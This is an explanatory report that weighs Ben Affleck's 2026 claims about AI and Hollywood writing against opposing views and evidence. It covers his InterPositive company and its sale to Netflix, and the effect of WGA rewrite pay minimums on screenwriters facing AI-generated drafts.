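# Ben Affleck on AI and Hollywood writers: his claims, the opposing views and the evidence

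## What Affleck said to Joe Rogan

Ben Affleck is an American actor, director and screenwriter. He and Matt Damon won an Academy Award for the screenplay of *Good Will Hunting*, and he later directed *Argo*, which won best picture. In January 2026 they appeared on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*, where Affleck spoke for a few minutes about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on a large body of existing work. He expected it to make films cheaper to produce, but doubted that it would write anything meaningful or make whole films by itself. A clip of his answer spread widely. Many writers and performers in the industry fear for their jobs, and a few companies are already building AI performers and AI-made films.

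### The unions, the strikes and the making of a script

Film and television writers in the US belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and screen actors and other performers belong to SAG-AFTRA. Both unions, also called guilds, negotiate contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. These contracts set minimum pay and working terms for most of the industry.

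Both unions went on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days from 2 May and the actors from July to November. Streaming pay and AI were both large parts of the dispute. Writers and actors won some limits on the use of AI in the contracts that followed, Fortune (2024) reported.

The writers' strong worry about AI has to do with how a script gets made. A screenwriter may start with a treatment, a prose summary of the story, and then deliver a first draft. Producers, the director and the studio give notes, and the script goes through one or more rewrites. A lighter revision near the end is called a polish. The writer usually earns a separate fee for each step, and the producer can hire somebody else for the next one. Most scripts never become films, and those that do often go through many rewrites, according to Fortune (2023), which described screenwriters during the strike as already accustomed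 to being replaced. The screenwriter Jonterri Gadson told the magazine that writers did not want to become "gig workers, just revising what AI does". A rewrite pays less than a first draft, so a studio could save money by getting a first draft from a machine, however poor, and hiring a writer to repair it.

### The interview

The conversation was episode 2440 of the podcast. Damon and Affleck had come to promote *The Rip*, a crime film that premiered on Netflix on 16 January, according to the episode description on Apple's *Ben Affleck* page. Joe Carnahan wrote and directed the film, Damon and Affleck star in it, and their company, Artists Equity, produced it.

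StationLM's *#2440* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the episode, with no speaker labels and some garbled phrases ("you can sue me" appears as "you consume me"). The technology writer M. G. Siegler printed a cleaner version of the AI passage, with the speakers named, in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*. Fox News also quoted much of the passage. The three versions differ slightly in wording but agree on nearly all the substance.

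AI came up after a long discussion of the economics of film. Affleck had been explaining a bonus scheme for the crew of *The Rip*, and had described film work as a middle-class craft job that people need to be able to rely on. Rogan said that much of the strikes had been about AI, and asked where the biggest problem would be. He mentioned companies that want to own the digital rights to extras forever, AI-written films, and scenes with no people in them. Damon passed the question to Affleck as the one with expertise.

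Affleck began by comparing AI to electricity. He said a lot would happen because of AI, some of it good and some of it deadly, and that it made no sense to talk about it in a blanket way. He said that what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes is "really shitty", because by its nature "it goes to the mean, to the average". He also called AI unreliable and said he could not stand to see what it writes.

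All three products run on large language models, a kind of generative AI that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For example, after "The letter arrived two days" it might give "late" a probability of 0.7, "later" 0.2 and "early" 0.1. Always picking the most probable token would produce "late" every time, but most chatbots pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature can make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, those of the same three words become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The model learns its probabilities from an enormous quantity of human writing. Post-training, a later stage that often rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, then changes those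 probabilities.

No step in this process averages stories together, so "the mean" is a figure of speech. The idea behind it is reasonable, because common continuations get high probabilities and a text made of likely choices may well read as typical. But the model predicts one token at a time, and its predictions depend on what the user has asked for, so we can't tell from the mechanism alone how ordinary a finished story will be.

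Affleck did see one use for the software in writing. A writer whose plot needs a letter to arrive two days late can ask it for examples of ways to arrange that. Most of the coverage picked up his next remark, "I actually don't think it's very likely" that AI will write anything meaningful, or in particular that it will be "making movies from whole cloth". His example was Tilly Norwood, an AI-made character that the company Particle6 presents as an actress. "That's bullshit," he said, adding that he did not think it would happen.

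Affleck expected AI to be a tool, "just like" visual effects. He said it would need "language around it", by which he seems to have meant contract or legal terms, and that people would need to protect their names and likenesses. He was confident they could, because images can carry watermarks and the laws already exist. He cannot sell Rogan's picture, for example, and Rogan could sue him if he tried. He thought the guilds would manage the rest.

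All his examples of the tool in use came from production. Actors could play a North Pole scene in parkas somewhere warmer and concentrate on their performances, while software added the Arctic setting. He compared this with the old studio trick of filming Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn in a stationary car in front of a moving background. He pointed out that film-makers have long used computers to multiply extras, as with the orcs of Middle-earth and the stadium crowd in *Invictus*, and that guild rules already cover how many union extras a production must use. He also said that AI would take over rendering now done by "500 guys in Singapore" at two dollars an hour, which he presented as a saving, though those 500 people would lose their work.

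Affleck said people feel "existential dread" that AI will wipe everything out, but he thought history pointed towards slow and incremental adoption. This echoed a discussion earlier in the episode about how cinema survived television. A new medium takes some of the audience, but people still go to the movies. He said much of the talk of upheaval comes from people who need to justify what their companies are worth. In his account, they promise that there will be no more work in two years, or that the next model will be three times as good, because they need investors to pay for data centres.

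To explain why the promise would fail, Affleck said that ChatGPT-5 was about 25 percent better than ChatGPT-4 and needed about four times as much electricity and data. He named no test or source for either number. He said progress had been steep at first and was "now sort of leveling off", and that AI would still improve, but at great expense. Many users had wanted the older model back, he said, because the vast majority of people use AI as a companion to chat with at night, which he thought had no economic value and little social value. On film, he concluded that AI would be good at filling in the places that are "expensive and burdensome", and that it was "always going to rely fundamentally on the human artistic aspects".

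Rogan replied that the more common AI becomes, the more people will value things made by people, such as a handmade table or a Claire Danes performance. Damon said no AI could do what Dwayne Johnson did for a scene in *The Smashing Machine*. Johnson's character, in hospital after an overdose, bursts into tears and pulls the sheet over his head. Johnson had told Damon that he built the scene from memories of how his father used to talk his way around a substance problem and of his mother pulling up a hospital sheet when she heard that she had cancer.

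### Nine claims

Affleck's answer combined several arguments, and some could be right even if others are wrong. They concern the software, the law, the unions and the motives of technology companies, and he was more confident in some than in others. Siegler responded to the passage almost line by line within about a week. His responses are a useful first check because he liked the interview but still disputed a good part of it.

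| Claim | How Affleck put it | Siegler's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI writing "goes to the mean" | Flatly, as the nature of the software | Mostly agrees, but finds it too dismissive of the interesting results |
| AI helps with small problems, such as a delayed letter | Flatly, from one example | Agrees |
| AI is unlikely to write anything meaningful or make whole films | As a matter of likelihood, then "bullshit" | Disagrees about "meaningful"; expects AI-made films that few will watch once the novelty fades |
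| AI will be a tool, like visual effects | As a forecast | Agrees, as one tool among several |
| The law already protects a person's likeness | Flatly | Thinks he overlooks people who will want to license their likeness for money |
| The guilds will manage AI | "I think" | Waits to see how much the unions will have to do with it |
| Adoption is slow and incremental | As his reading of history | Agrees; expects some job losses, spread over time, and new kinds of job |
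| Talk of upheaval serves company valuations | As true of "a lot of" the talk | Too dismissive; thinks most of the companies are acting rationally |
| Progress is levelling off | Flatly, with figures | Agrees that further gains will cost more; rejects "no value" as too sweeping |

Siegler rightly distinguishes two readings of the third claim. Affleck may have meant that AI will be unable to produce a complete film, or that it will never produce one worth watching. Better software could disprove the first, while the second depends on what audiences think. "Meaningful" is even harder to test, and Siegler calls it subjective.

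Affleck said that AI "needs to have language around it" but also that the laws are already there, which seem somewhat at odds. His example, somebody selling another person's picture, is the easy case. It leaves out the performer who signs away a likeness under pressure, which is close to what Rogan had asked about when he brought up the extras.

Companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate, so Affleck's argument about valuations is grounds for checking their forecasts against other evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false. His scepticism about the technology therefore rests mostly on his claim that progress is levelling off. Fox News quotes him as saying "So they say that's like plateauing", which would make this somebody else's opinion, while Siegler quotes him as saying "So that's plateauing". The difference hardly matters, because in both versions he goes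 straight on to say in his own voice that the line is flattening.

### Where the headlines went further

Affleck had said "very likely", but some accounts of his remarks soon dropped the qualification. The Independent's *Ben Affleck says AI ‘very unlikely’ to make meaningful films* kept it in the headline and the text, but the title on the video itself introduced his reasons why AI "will never replace actors or screenwriters". The film account DiscussingFilm used nearly the same "never" wording in a post on X, which The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck downplays AI fears in Hollywood* reproduced. Far Out's *Ben Affleck dismisses potential existential threat of AI in Hollywood* applied "bullshit" to the existential threat, though Affleck had used the word about AI making whole films. Its quotation also left out "very likely" and added "only" before the 25 percent. No Film School's *Ben Affleck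 and Matt Damon Tear Apart the Myth of AI Replacing Creatives* described AI as "fundamentally incapable" of meaningful writing, a phrase Affleck did not use.

The headline writers had some basis for their wording. Affleck's closing remark that AI would "always" rely on human artistry comes close to "never", and "I don't think that's going to happen" is fairly firm. Still, calling something unlikely is different from calling it impossible, because an exception or two would disprove only the second claim.

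The coverage distorted Affleck's remarks about Tilly Norwood even more. Bounding Into Comics' *Ben Affleck Dismisses Fears Of AI‑Made Movies And “Actors” Like Tilly Norwood* has him rejecting both AI-made films and AI-made actors. The Express Tribune likewise reported that he dismissed claims that AI performers could soon replace real ones. In the interview, he mentioned Norwood once, as an example of a film made entirely by AI. The example was odd because Norwood is a synthetic performer, an AI-made character that is used like an actor and is not a copy of any particular person. Such a performer could appear in a film that people write, direct and shoot. Affleck did not say whether he thought that would happen.

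Damon's story about Johnson comes closer to an argument against AI actors. No Film School wrongly credited Affleck with Damon's line that no AI could do it, and credited Damon with Rogan's remark about real things made by real people. TechRadar's *‘I can’t stand what it writes’* correctly credits the Johnson line to Damon.

### Reception

The clip spread on social media over the weekend of 17 and 18 January, and the posts that BroBible collected were mostly admiring. One user wrote in a popular post that Affleck understood the limits of AI better than 99 percent of the venture capitalists investing in it. Another called AI "a mediocrity machine" and a debt scheme, which is much harsher than anything Affleck said. Sanjay (2026) reported in *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Sides With Ben Affleck On AI Critique* that Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008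 crash, called the remarks "familiar and on point" and better delivered than he could have managed. Burry was already a critic of the AI boom. His praise shows that Affleck's argument about valuations appealed to sceptical investors, but it is not evidence about whether AI can write.

No Film School's writer was happy to find another sceptic and took the interview to mean that AI was not coming for jobs any time soon. That reading is generous, since Affleck had just described replacing the renderers in Singapore. Rowan Davies at TechRadar found the two actors' views reasonable from a creative standpoint but feared that Affleck was "really downplaying" the influence AI could have in years to come.

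Affleck had made these points before. Siegler noted that people were replying with older clips of him on the same subject. In 2024, *Fortune* reported his suggestion that AI might let a studio make two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one.

A business deal changed how Affleck's remarks were received. He had told Rogan that "we've been spending time looking at this", but in the exchange on AI he did not mention InterPositive, a company he had founded to build AI tools for film production. Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it was buying the company and taking him on as a senior adviser. The commentator Govaere did not think this made Affleck dishonest, but thought it made his words more revealing, since he was helping to shape the version of AI that Hollywood might accept. His undisclosed stake is a reason to look harder at his more comfortable forecasts, especially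 that AI would remain a tool and that the guilds would keep it in check. In Box of Amazing's *Ben Affleck is Human*, Rahim Hirji wrote that he had considered Affleck a sceptic, then read about the sale a few weeks later and went back to the interviews. This time he noticed the 500 people in Singapore, whom Affleck had mentioned matter-of-factly.

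## Affleck's case that AI is a production tool

More than a year before he met Rogan, Affleck was already arguing that AI would be a production tool, and he continued to after selling his company. His core argument hardly changed in that time, but his predictions about visual effects workers changed a good deal.

### November 2024 to October 2026

Affleck gave the fullest early version of this case in November 2024 at Delivering Alpha, an investor conference run by the business channel CNBC. *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’* (Berger, 2024) quotes him calling AI a "craftsman at best". He meant that it imitates and recombines what already exists, so it can write verse that sounds Elizabethan but cannot write Shakespeare. "Craftsman is knowing how to work," he said. "Art is knowing when to stop." He thought that judging when a work is finished takes taste, which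 would be very difficult for AI to learn. He also said that AI could not put a few actors in a room and shape what they do, and would not be able to "for a meaningful period of time".

Affleck also argued that AI would lower costs by taking over the laborious, less creative and more costly parts of film-making, so more people could afford to make the next *Good Will Hunting*. He imagined fans paying for their own AI-made episodes of *Succession*, with plots they chose. The episodes would be "a little janky", he admitted, but with negotiated rights they might replace the income from DVDs, whose loss had taken 15 to 20 percent out of the economics of film. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," he said, because AI was going to "hammer that space". The law firm Perkins Coie later wrote that his remarks had set off a firestorm among Hollywood's rank and file.

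He kept the same division of labour when he spoke to Rogan in January 2026, but talked less about art and more about the software's limits. At Bloomberg's Screentime conference in the autumn, he described his initial alarm about AI. "I kind of had a heart attack," he said, according to The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026). He had called Damon and told him they must make as many films as possible in the next few years "because we're finished".

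By then he saw AI as "another form of computing". Fore (2026), in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, reported that he called forecasts of human extinction and of the loss of half of white-collar jobs "propaganda", but worried about his children's schooling and about "learned helplessness". He was firmer than before about film, and did not believe that anyone would ever be able to "just type it in and make a movie that people want to see".

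Affleck grew more confident over these two years, even though the software improved. In 2024 he limited the claim to the present and some years beyond, in January 2026 he called an AI-made film unlikely, and by October he was saying "ever". The October version is the hardest to refute, because it concerns films that people *want* to see, and better pictures alone would not settle whether people want to see an AI-made film. It also conflicts somewhat with his *Succession* idea, since ordering a custom episode is not far from typing in a request for a film.

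Affleck's message on jobs shifted from warning to reassurance. In 2024 he told investors that effects workers were in trouble. He later told the Bloomberg audience that he had set out to build something that "did not displace people" and that films using AI were employing more people. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* attributes his shift from talking about costs to talking about "creators" to salesmanship. The audiences also differed, since investors want to hear about savings and film-makers want to hear that they will keep control.

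### The argument at full strength

Much of a film's budget pays for work that audiences notice only when it goes wrong, such as flying a crew to the Arctic, painting out the cable that holds up a stunt performer, or reshooting a scene because a cup moved between takes. If software can do this work more cheaply, audiences lose nothing they care about. They come for the performances and the choices behind them, including where to put the camera, which take to use and when to end a scene. Those choices depend on judgement that, in Affleck's words for Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, "takes decades to build". So film-makers could spend less on each film, or make more of them, without making them worse.

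Netflix's experience so far supports the part about software taking over costly work. By mid-July 2026, 300 of its titles had used generative AI, mostly in post-production, the stage after filming. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reported that the company made 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* in half the usual time and at half the cost. Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, said that some productions would otherwise have had to cut back important shots. Newsshooter reported that the effects team on an earlier Argentine series, *The Eternaut*, finished a shot of a collapsing building about ten times faster than by traditional methods. Netflix has an obvious interest in such figures, but it is using AI roughly where Affleck said it would be useful. Sarandos also said that the savings would probably go into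 more programmes, though this is still only a promise.

The argument is weaker where it separates costly work from creative work. Film accounts already make a similar division. Writers, directors, producers and principal actors are "above the line", and nearly everyone else, from lighting crews to set dressers and effects artists, is "below the line". The A.V. Club objected that people below the line also make thousands of small judgements on a film. Hirji's essay in Box of Amazing raised a concern about training. A junior artist who spends a year painting wires out of shots learns where the eye goes and when an image has been overworked, and so acquires the taste that Affleck prizes. Hirji gave no figures for this, and effects artists may well learn taste in other ways. But if he is right, using AI for this work would save money now and leave the industry with fewer people of good judgement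 in twenty years.

Even if taste remains human, Affleck's argument does not establish how many people a film needs. It would still hold if one director chose among versions made by a machine. It also leaves open whether screenwriting counts as creative work. Affleck treats it as creative, yet he was happy to let the software help with the delayed letter. A producer under pressure might go further and treat a whole first draft as one of the expensive, burdensome parts.

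### The comparison with visual effects

The comparison works best for his older examples. In the Tracy and Hepburn driving scenes, a picture replaced a location, and the director and actors worked as before. His North Pole scene does the same with a more convincing picture. Tiling a crowd is similar, in that the crew films a few hundred extras in one block of seats, moves them to the next block, and joins the pieces into a full stadium. Audiences accepted both the driving scenes and the tiled crowds.

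AI can also do work that nobody would have paid people to do. In rotoscoping, an artist traces the outline of a figure frame by frame so that it can be altered separately from its background. A 100-minute film at 24 frames a second has 144,000 frames, so tracing the characters throughout is very expensive. *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush* (Hogg, 2026) describes an AI tool that makes this affordable, developed by the colourist Seth Ricart and the cinematographer Zak Mulligan. Ricart and Mulligan belong to the trades Affleck has in mind when he says artists will control the software.

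His rendering example fits less well. Rendering is the step in which computers calculate the finished image, so the "500 guys in Singapore" were presumably doing related work, such as rotoscoping and compositing (combining separate layers into one picture). Digital effects took jobs from extras and model-makers but created much of this work, which needed large teams of artists at computers. Affleck now expects AI to shrink those teams. The history he cites is good evidence that cinema survives a new technique, but it offers much less reassurance to the people who practise the old one.

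Another objection is that many video generators, unlike ordinary compositing programs, were trained on huge collections that include copyrighted work. Affleck accepts it. He told Bloomberg that most of the models in use had learned from the work of people he knew, that this made him uncomfortable, and that he did not think it was a viable business.

Finally, Affleck's comparison covers only production tools, which clean up or adjust footage. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* distinguished these from generative models, which create new video, and synthetic performances, which put an actor's face or voice on screen in the actor's absence. The comparison gives no reason to think that a studio that likes production tools will refuse the other two. Netflix has already used AI to recreate Gene Wilder's voice for a Wonka-themed show, according to TechRadar's *Netflix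 shows its love for AI once again*.

### How InterPositive works

Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022 after seeing that AI video would "often fall apart", he said in an interview quoted by TheWrap. The company worked in secret under the name Fin Bone LLC. Its engineers and film-makers shot their own footage on a soundstage, with the equipment and routines of a normal production, instead of collecting existing films. Using their own footage dealt with Affleck's worry about other people's work and gave the team control over what the models would learn. He told Bloomberg that they spent eight months shooting footage and training the models.

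*What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company* (Follows, 2026) describes a 68-page patent that InterPositive obtained in December 2025. InterPositive's system learns how a shot is made, whereas most vision software learns to recognise what is in an image, such as a dog or a car. It trains on frames from video clips, paired with labels for the lens, the camera's movement and angle, and how much of the picture is in focus. It also learns parallax, the way near objects shift faster than distant ones when the camera moves, which gives a picture its sense of depth. After training, it can describe unlabelled footage in the terms a cinematographer would use.

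Affleck's other filings add lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so that a model can connect the flat image with the three-dimensional set. One application describes combining lidar and camera data to generate artificial examples, training the model on these and on labelled dailies (the raw footage shot each day), and then adjusting it using feedback from real productions. A US patent examiner rejected that application as obvious in light of earlier work, as the office's letter in Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026) shows. The applicant can still ask for reconsideration, and a related lidar patent has been granted. Patents record what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what its product does.

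A film production feeds in its own dailies and gets a model fitted to that film. "You are building a model from your own material," Affleck said in a video that Jon Peddie Research quoted. Storytellers and Silicon's *The Other Compression* explained that this model learns the production's lenses, lighting, framing and editing style. If a crew shoots a scene at a kitchen table over two days, the dailies show the room from several angles, the actors in costume and the light from the window, and these give the model far more information than a written description would.

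The editor can then use it for repairs. Michigan Public (2026) quoted Affleck's list, which includes removing stunt wires, reframing a shot, changing the lighting, improving a background and getting "a shot you missed". Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) added colour adjustment. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* gave a continuity example, in which a coffee cup moved between takes and an editor could put it back without a reshoot.

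A system that makes video from a text prompt has only the user's description of a shot to work from. It typically begins with random noise and removes it in steps until the result fits the description. It may produce a beautiful kitchen, but in the next shot the table may be different and the actor's face may have changed slightly, because the description didn't specify those details. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of how film-makers use these systems, examined ways to keep characters recognisable, the style coherent and the movement continuous. InterPositive's users avoid much of this difficulty because a camera has already recorded the actor and the room.

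No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* concluded that InterPositive was not a generative AI video company. That goes too far, because the software generates images no camera recorded, both when it fills the space behind a deleted wire and when it supplies a missed shot. The real difference is how much existing footage limits the result. It limits a wire removal tightly, a new background less, and a whole shot less still. The 2025 survey found that film-makers were increasingly mixing real footage with generated elements.

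### The savings in the patent filing

Affleck made his most detailed statement about costs in a patent application he filed in November 2024, the month of his CNBC appearance. Dade Hayes of the trade paper Deadline obtained the application, and Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* reported the projected savings based on his account.

| Part of the budget | Projected saving |
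|---|---|
| Background actors and stand-ins | 70% |
| Visual effects | about 50% |
| Set dressing | 40% |
| Production units away from the main location | 40% |
| Art department | 30% |
| All below-the-line costs | at least 10% to 20% |

In a worked example, the system cuts a below-the-line budget of $32.1 million by $7 million, or nearly 22 percent, slightly more than the range in the last row. These are a seller's projections, and according to the application, AI firms could charge a fraction of the savings as their fee. Moneywise calculated that a 20 percent cut to Netflix's roughly $18 billion of yearly content spending would save more than $3.5 billion. That estimate is too high because the projected percentage applies only to below-the-line costs, and Netflix's content spending covers much more than those.

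The savings in the table don't fit well with the description of InterPositive as a post-production tool. Repairing finished footage cannot cut set dressing costs by 40 percent, because the production has already paid for the set. To save that money, the production has to build less and plan for software to supply the rest. Affleck's North Pole scene is an example of what Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+, calls a "gray stage" workflow, in which actors perform on a bare soundstage and AI adds the backgrounds, extras and lighting later.

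The largest percentage saving is on background actors, who are performers. A production that saves 70 percent on extras and stand-ins is replacing some human performances, however small, so Affleck's third step, that performances stay human, needs an exception for background actors. Affleck wrote in Netflix's announcement that his models focused on "filmmaking techniques — rather than performances", and The Next Web (2026) accepted that InterPositive avoided synthetic performances by design. That may be true of leading roles.

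### The sale to Netflix and *Animals*

All 16 of InterPositive's employees moved to Netflix with the sale in March 2026. A week before announcing the purchase, Netflix had signed a deal for the first look at projects from Artists Equity. Netflix did not disclose the price. Six days after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited people familiar with the terms, who said the cash payment was lower than that, with further payments if the company met performance targets. A later Netflix filing reported about $587 million in cash, or about $37 million per employee. The filing does not name InterPositive, as Zol FM noted, but refers to the deal announced on 5 March. Moneywise ranked the deal second among Netflix's acquisitions, after the Roald Dahl Story Company.

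Affleck wrote that he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access to the tools. Newsshooter pointed out that Netflix now owns them exclusively and can keep them from other studios. If it does, the tools will do little for the unknown film-makers Affleck hoped to help in 2024, unless they work for Netflix. The director David Fincher has already used the tools on a film with Brad Pitt, according to Moneywise. Sarandos told investors in July that it was still "early days" for results from the acquisition.

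Affleck used AI on *Animals*, a thriller he directed that came out on Netflix in October 2026. At the Bloomberg event he said that he had used it "for lots of things" in the film but declined to list them, because film-makers try to create an illusion of reality. He compared listing them to a magician telling the audience before the show where the second rabbit is. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) reported that he also offered the film as a good example of ethical use, since it was "a very human movie".

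A film is not much of an example if nobody knows which parts to look at, though it is reasonable to want to protect the illusion, particularly before a release. Affleck soon broke his silence and discussed his use of AI in the film with Chitwood (2026), in *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*, just as the film reached Netflix.

### The conflict of interest

Affleck owned an AI company throughout the 2023 strikes and when he spoke at the CNBC conference and on Rogan's podcast. The company's earliest known patent filing dates from June 2024, five months before he told investors that effects workers were in trouble. He did not mention the company when he called AI a harmless tool on the podcast in January, so listeners had no way of knowing that he was selling one himself. The sale followed about seven weeks later.

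*Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix* (Winston, 2026) describes the reaction to the news. The Ankler saw a wider pattern of stars who warn in public that AI could take their jobs and invest in it privately. Winston contrasted the sale with Affleck's doubts about AI's creative abilities, as though he had reversed himself, but he hadn't really, because InterPositive builds production tools, the use of AI he had defended to Rogan. The fair complaint is that he did not disclose his stake.

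His stake also gave him no reason to praise AI in general. The firm repaired footage shot by people, so it stood to gain if studios believed his claims to Rogan that prompt-made films would fail, that the unions could live with production tools and that the big AI companies were overselling. Some of these claims may be true, but he had a financial reason to make all of them. He may have had one in October too, if the performance payments that Bloomberg's sources described were still to come.

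One can reply on Affleck's behalf that people who build a tool learn where it fails. He had watched AI video go wrong, paid for a dataset to fix some of the faults and worked with engineers for years, which is more than most commentators on either side have done. Follows thought that the patent he read supported the claim that InterPositive wanted to improve film-making rather than destroy it, and he doubted that many film-makers would object to software that describes their shots. But that patent covers only the part of the system that recognises camera work. A different filing covers the savings on extras and sets.

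Affleck's experience is a good reason to listen to him on what goes wrong in AI video and how an editor might use it. It is a much weaker reason to listen to him on screenplays, because InterPositive's tools work on images, or on whether ChatGPT has nearly stopped improving.

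## The writers' case for concern

Many screenwriters share Affleck's low opinion of AI writing but still fear for their work, because studios, not audiences, decide which writers to pay and how much. During the 2023 strike, Jonterri Gadson did not want writers to become "gig workers" for AI drafts. She took it for granted that AI can't do what writers do, but told Fortune of the studios, "I don't know that they believe that, necessarily." A studio that overrates the software may cut its writers' fees, and the writers lose that money whether or not the films get worse.

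### Good enough for the buyer

A studio can buy or generate a poor draft and then hire somebody to repair it, so viewers never see how poor it was. Even if studios go on needing good writers because people won't pay to watch bad films, as is commonly argued, audiences can't punish a studio for underpaying the person who rescued the script. Most scripts also never become films, so ticket sales can't measure their quality.

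Studios also have a reason to try using fewer writers. In reporting excerpted by Longreads (2025), Josh Rottenberg described screenwriting as historically one of the most expensive and least predictable parts of developing a film, and thought some executives might already imagine a future with fewer writers. One of his interviewees, Gupta, is keen on people and AI writing together but thinks AI is far from writing a good film alone. He says you could watch such a film, but "you're not going to like watching it."

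Some buyers may accept scripts that are merely watchable. Screenburn, an AI screenwriting tool, attracted more than 600 writers and five microdrama studios during its test period. Microdramas are serials with very short episodes. In *AI-AI-GO!*, Myers (2026) was unimpressed by the studios' interest because the form is known for formulaic stories with a cliffhanger every two minutes. He also noted that 600 writers is a small number compared with the WGA's 21,000 members. He is right, and writers who tried the tool may not rely on it. But good-enough scripts would probably sell first where stories are formulaic, so the studios' interest fits the writers' argument.

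The talent agency Tulsea and the research firm Ormax Media surveyed 254 writers in India, and the results give some evidence of what producers believe about AI. According to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Indian Screenwriters Sound a Distress Call as New Report Reveals Worsening Pay*, 68 percent felt that AI lowers the value of human creativity in producers' eyes. Half said that producers now expect faster work because they assume the writer is using AI. These are writers' impressions of what producers think, and the sample includes people who write for advertising and games. Still, a producer who assumes that AI makes writers faster may shorten deadlines whether or not it does.

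Writers can refuse bad terms more easily when there are many buyers. In July 2026 the WGA sued to stop the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros., two of the five companies that dominate the film industry. In its complaint, quoted by Techdirt, the guild argued that the merged company could hold down writers' wages and would offer them less work. The suit is not about AI, but the merger would leave a writer who turns down a low-paid rewrite with one fewer studio to go to.

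### What a rewrite pays

The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists the lowest fees studios may pay under the guild's contract. These are the film rates from May 2026 to May 2027. A film counts as high-budget if it costs $5 million or more.

| Job | High-budget film | Low-budget film |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, with treatment | $173,215 | $92,268 |
| Original screenplay, without treatment | $126,899 | $61,990 |
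| Page-one rewrite | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Polish | $23,077 | $15,148 |

Suppose a studio planning a $20 million thriller has a chatbot write a full draft. The plot roughly holds together, but the characters all talk alike, and the writer hired to fix it keeps the premise and little else. If the contract calls this job an original screenplay, the writer earns at least $92,305 for the first draft, twice the $46,152 minimum for a rewrite. The original screenplay contract also includes a second draft for at least $34,594, which brings the minimum to $126,899.

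The 2026 contract adds a fee for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, whether a person or AI wrote it. In the thriller example, this would add $11,348 to the ordinary rewrite fee, but the total would still be less than half the price of an original screenplay. On a low-budget film, it would add only $1,227. The higher fee applies only if the writer's individual contract uses the words "page-one rewrite", so a studio could ask for the same work as an ordinary rewrite.

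The label can also determine whether a writer qualifies for the guild's health plan. From July 2027, members will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify, according to the Writers Guild of America's summary of the new contract. By then, the minimum pay for an ordinary rewrite will be $47,537, which is below that threshold, while the minimum for a page-one rewrite will be $59,225, which is above it.

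The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under the guild's contract, a studio that gives someone an unpublished AI-generated screenplay to rework must treat that person as its first writer. The studio therefore can't pay less by treating the job as a rewrite. The risk of underpayment is greater when a producer hides where a draft came from or the employer hasn't signed the contract.

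Writers fear being hired cheaply to rewrite AI-generated drafts, but there is little sign so far that the major studios are trying this. In 2025 the guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on the results. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes John August, a screenwriter on the guild's negotiating committee, saying before the 2026 talks that the studios "are not trying to replace us with AI". These concessions are notable because the union has every reason to raise the alarm.

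The saving on a single film is small, which may help explain the studios' restraint. In the thriller example it is about 0.4 percent of the budget, hardly worth risking a film for. It looks more attractive over a whole year's development, since a studio that orders 50 scripts, most of which it will never film, would save about $4 million.

The Writers Guild of America is already fighting a smaller version of the same problem by telling members to refuse to let studios transcribe pitch meetings with AI. Writers usually pitch a story aloud and without pay, in the hope that the studio will hire them to write it. An AI transcript of the meeting gives the studio a rough written version of the story for free, whereas the minimum fee for an original story or treatment on a high-budget film is $69,228.

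### Fewer writers and less junior work

AI could also lead productions to hire fewer writers or keep them for less time. *Written By* described the worry as studios "piling more work onto fewer writers". In Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI's impact on their careers*, a television writer with about ten years' experience said a big concern was that AI would generate the ideas and scripts, and writers would come in only afterwards. A film writer hired by the week earns at least $7,511 a week. At that rate, ten weeks developing a script would bring in $75,110, while three weeks repairing one would bring in $22,533. Because the weekly rate would be the same in both cases, a union that bargains mainly over rates could miss the loss.

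Junior jobs may be easier to automate than senior ones. Studios and producers receive far more scripts than they can consider, so they pay readers to write coverage, a short summary with a verdict on whether to go further. Television writers' assistants take notes while the writers argue about the story, then turn the notes into outlines. People do this work mainly to learn why scripts fail and to meet writers who may hire them later.

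An article from RIT, a university in New York State, reported a warning that this apprenticeship was eroding rapidly as AI took over tasks from assistants and entry-level writers. According to the article, AI can already write effective coverage. If studios use AI for coverage, they save a reader's fee now but may have fewer experienced writers later, much as Hirji feared for effects artists.

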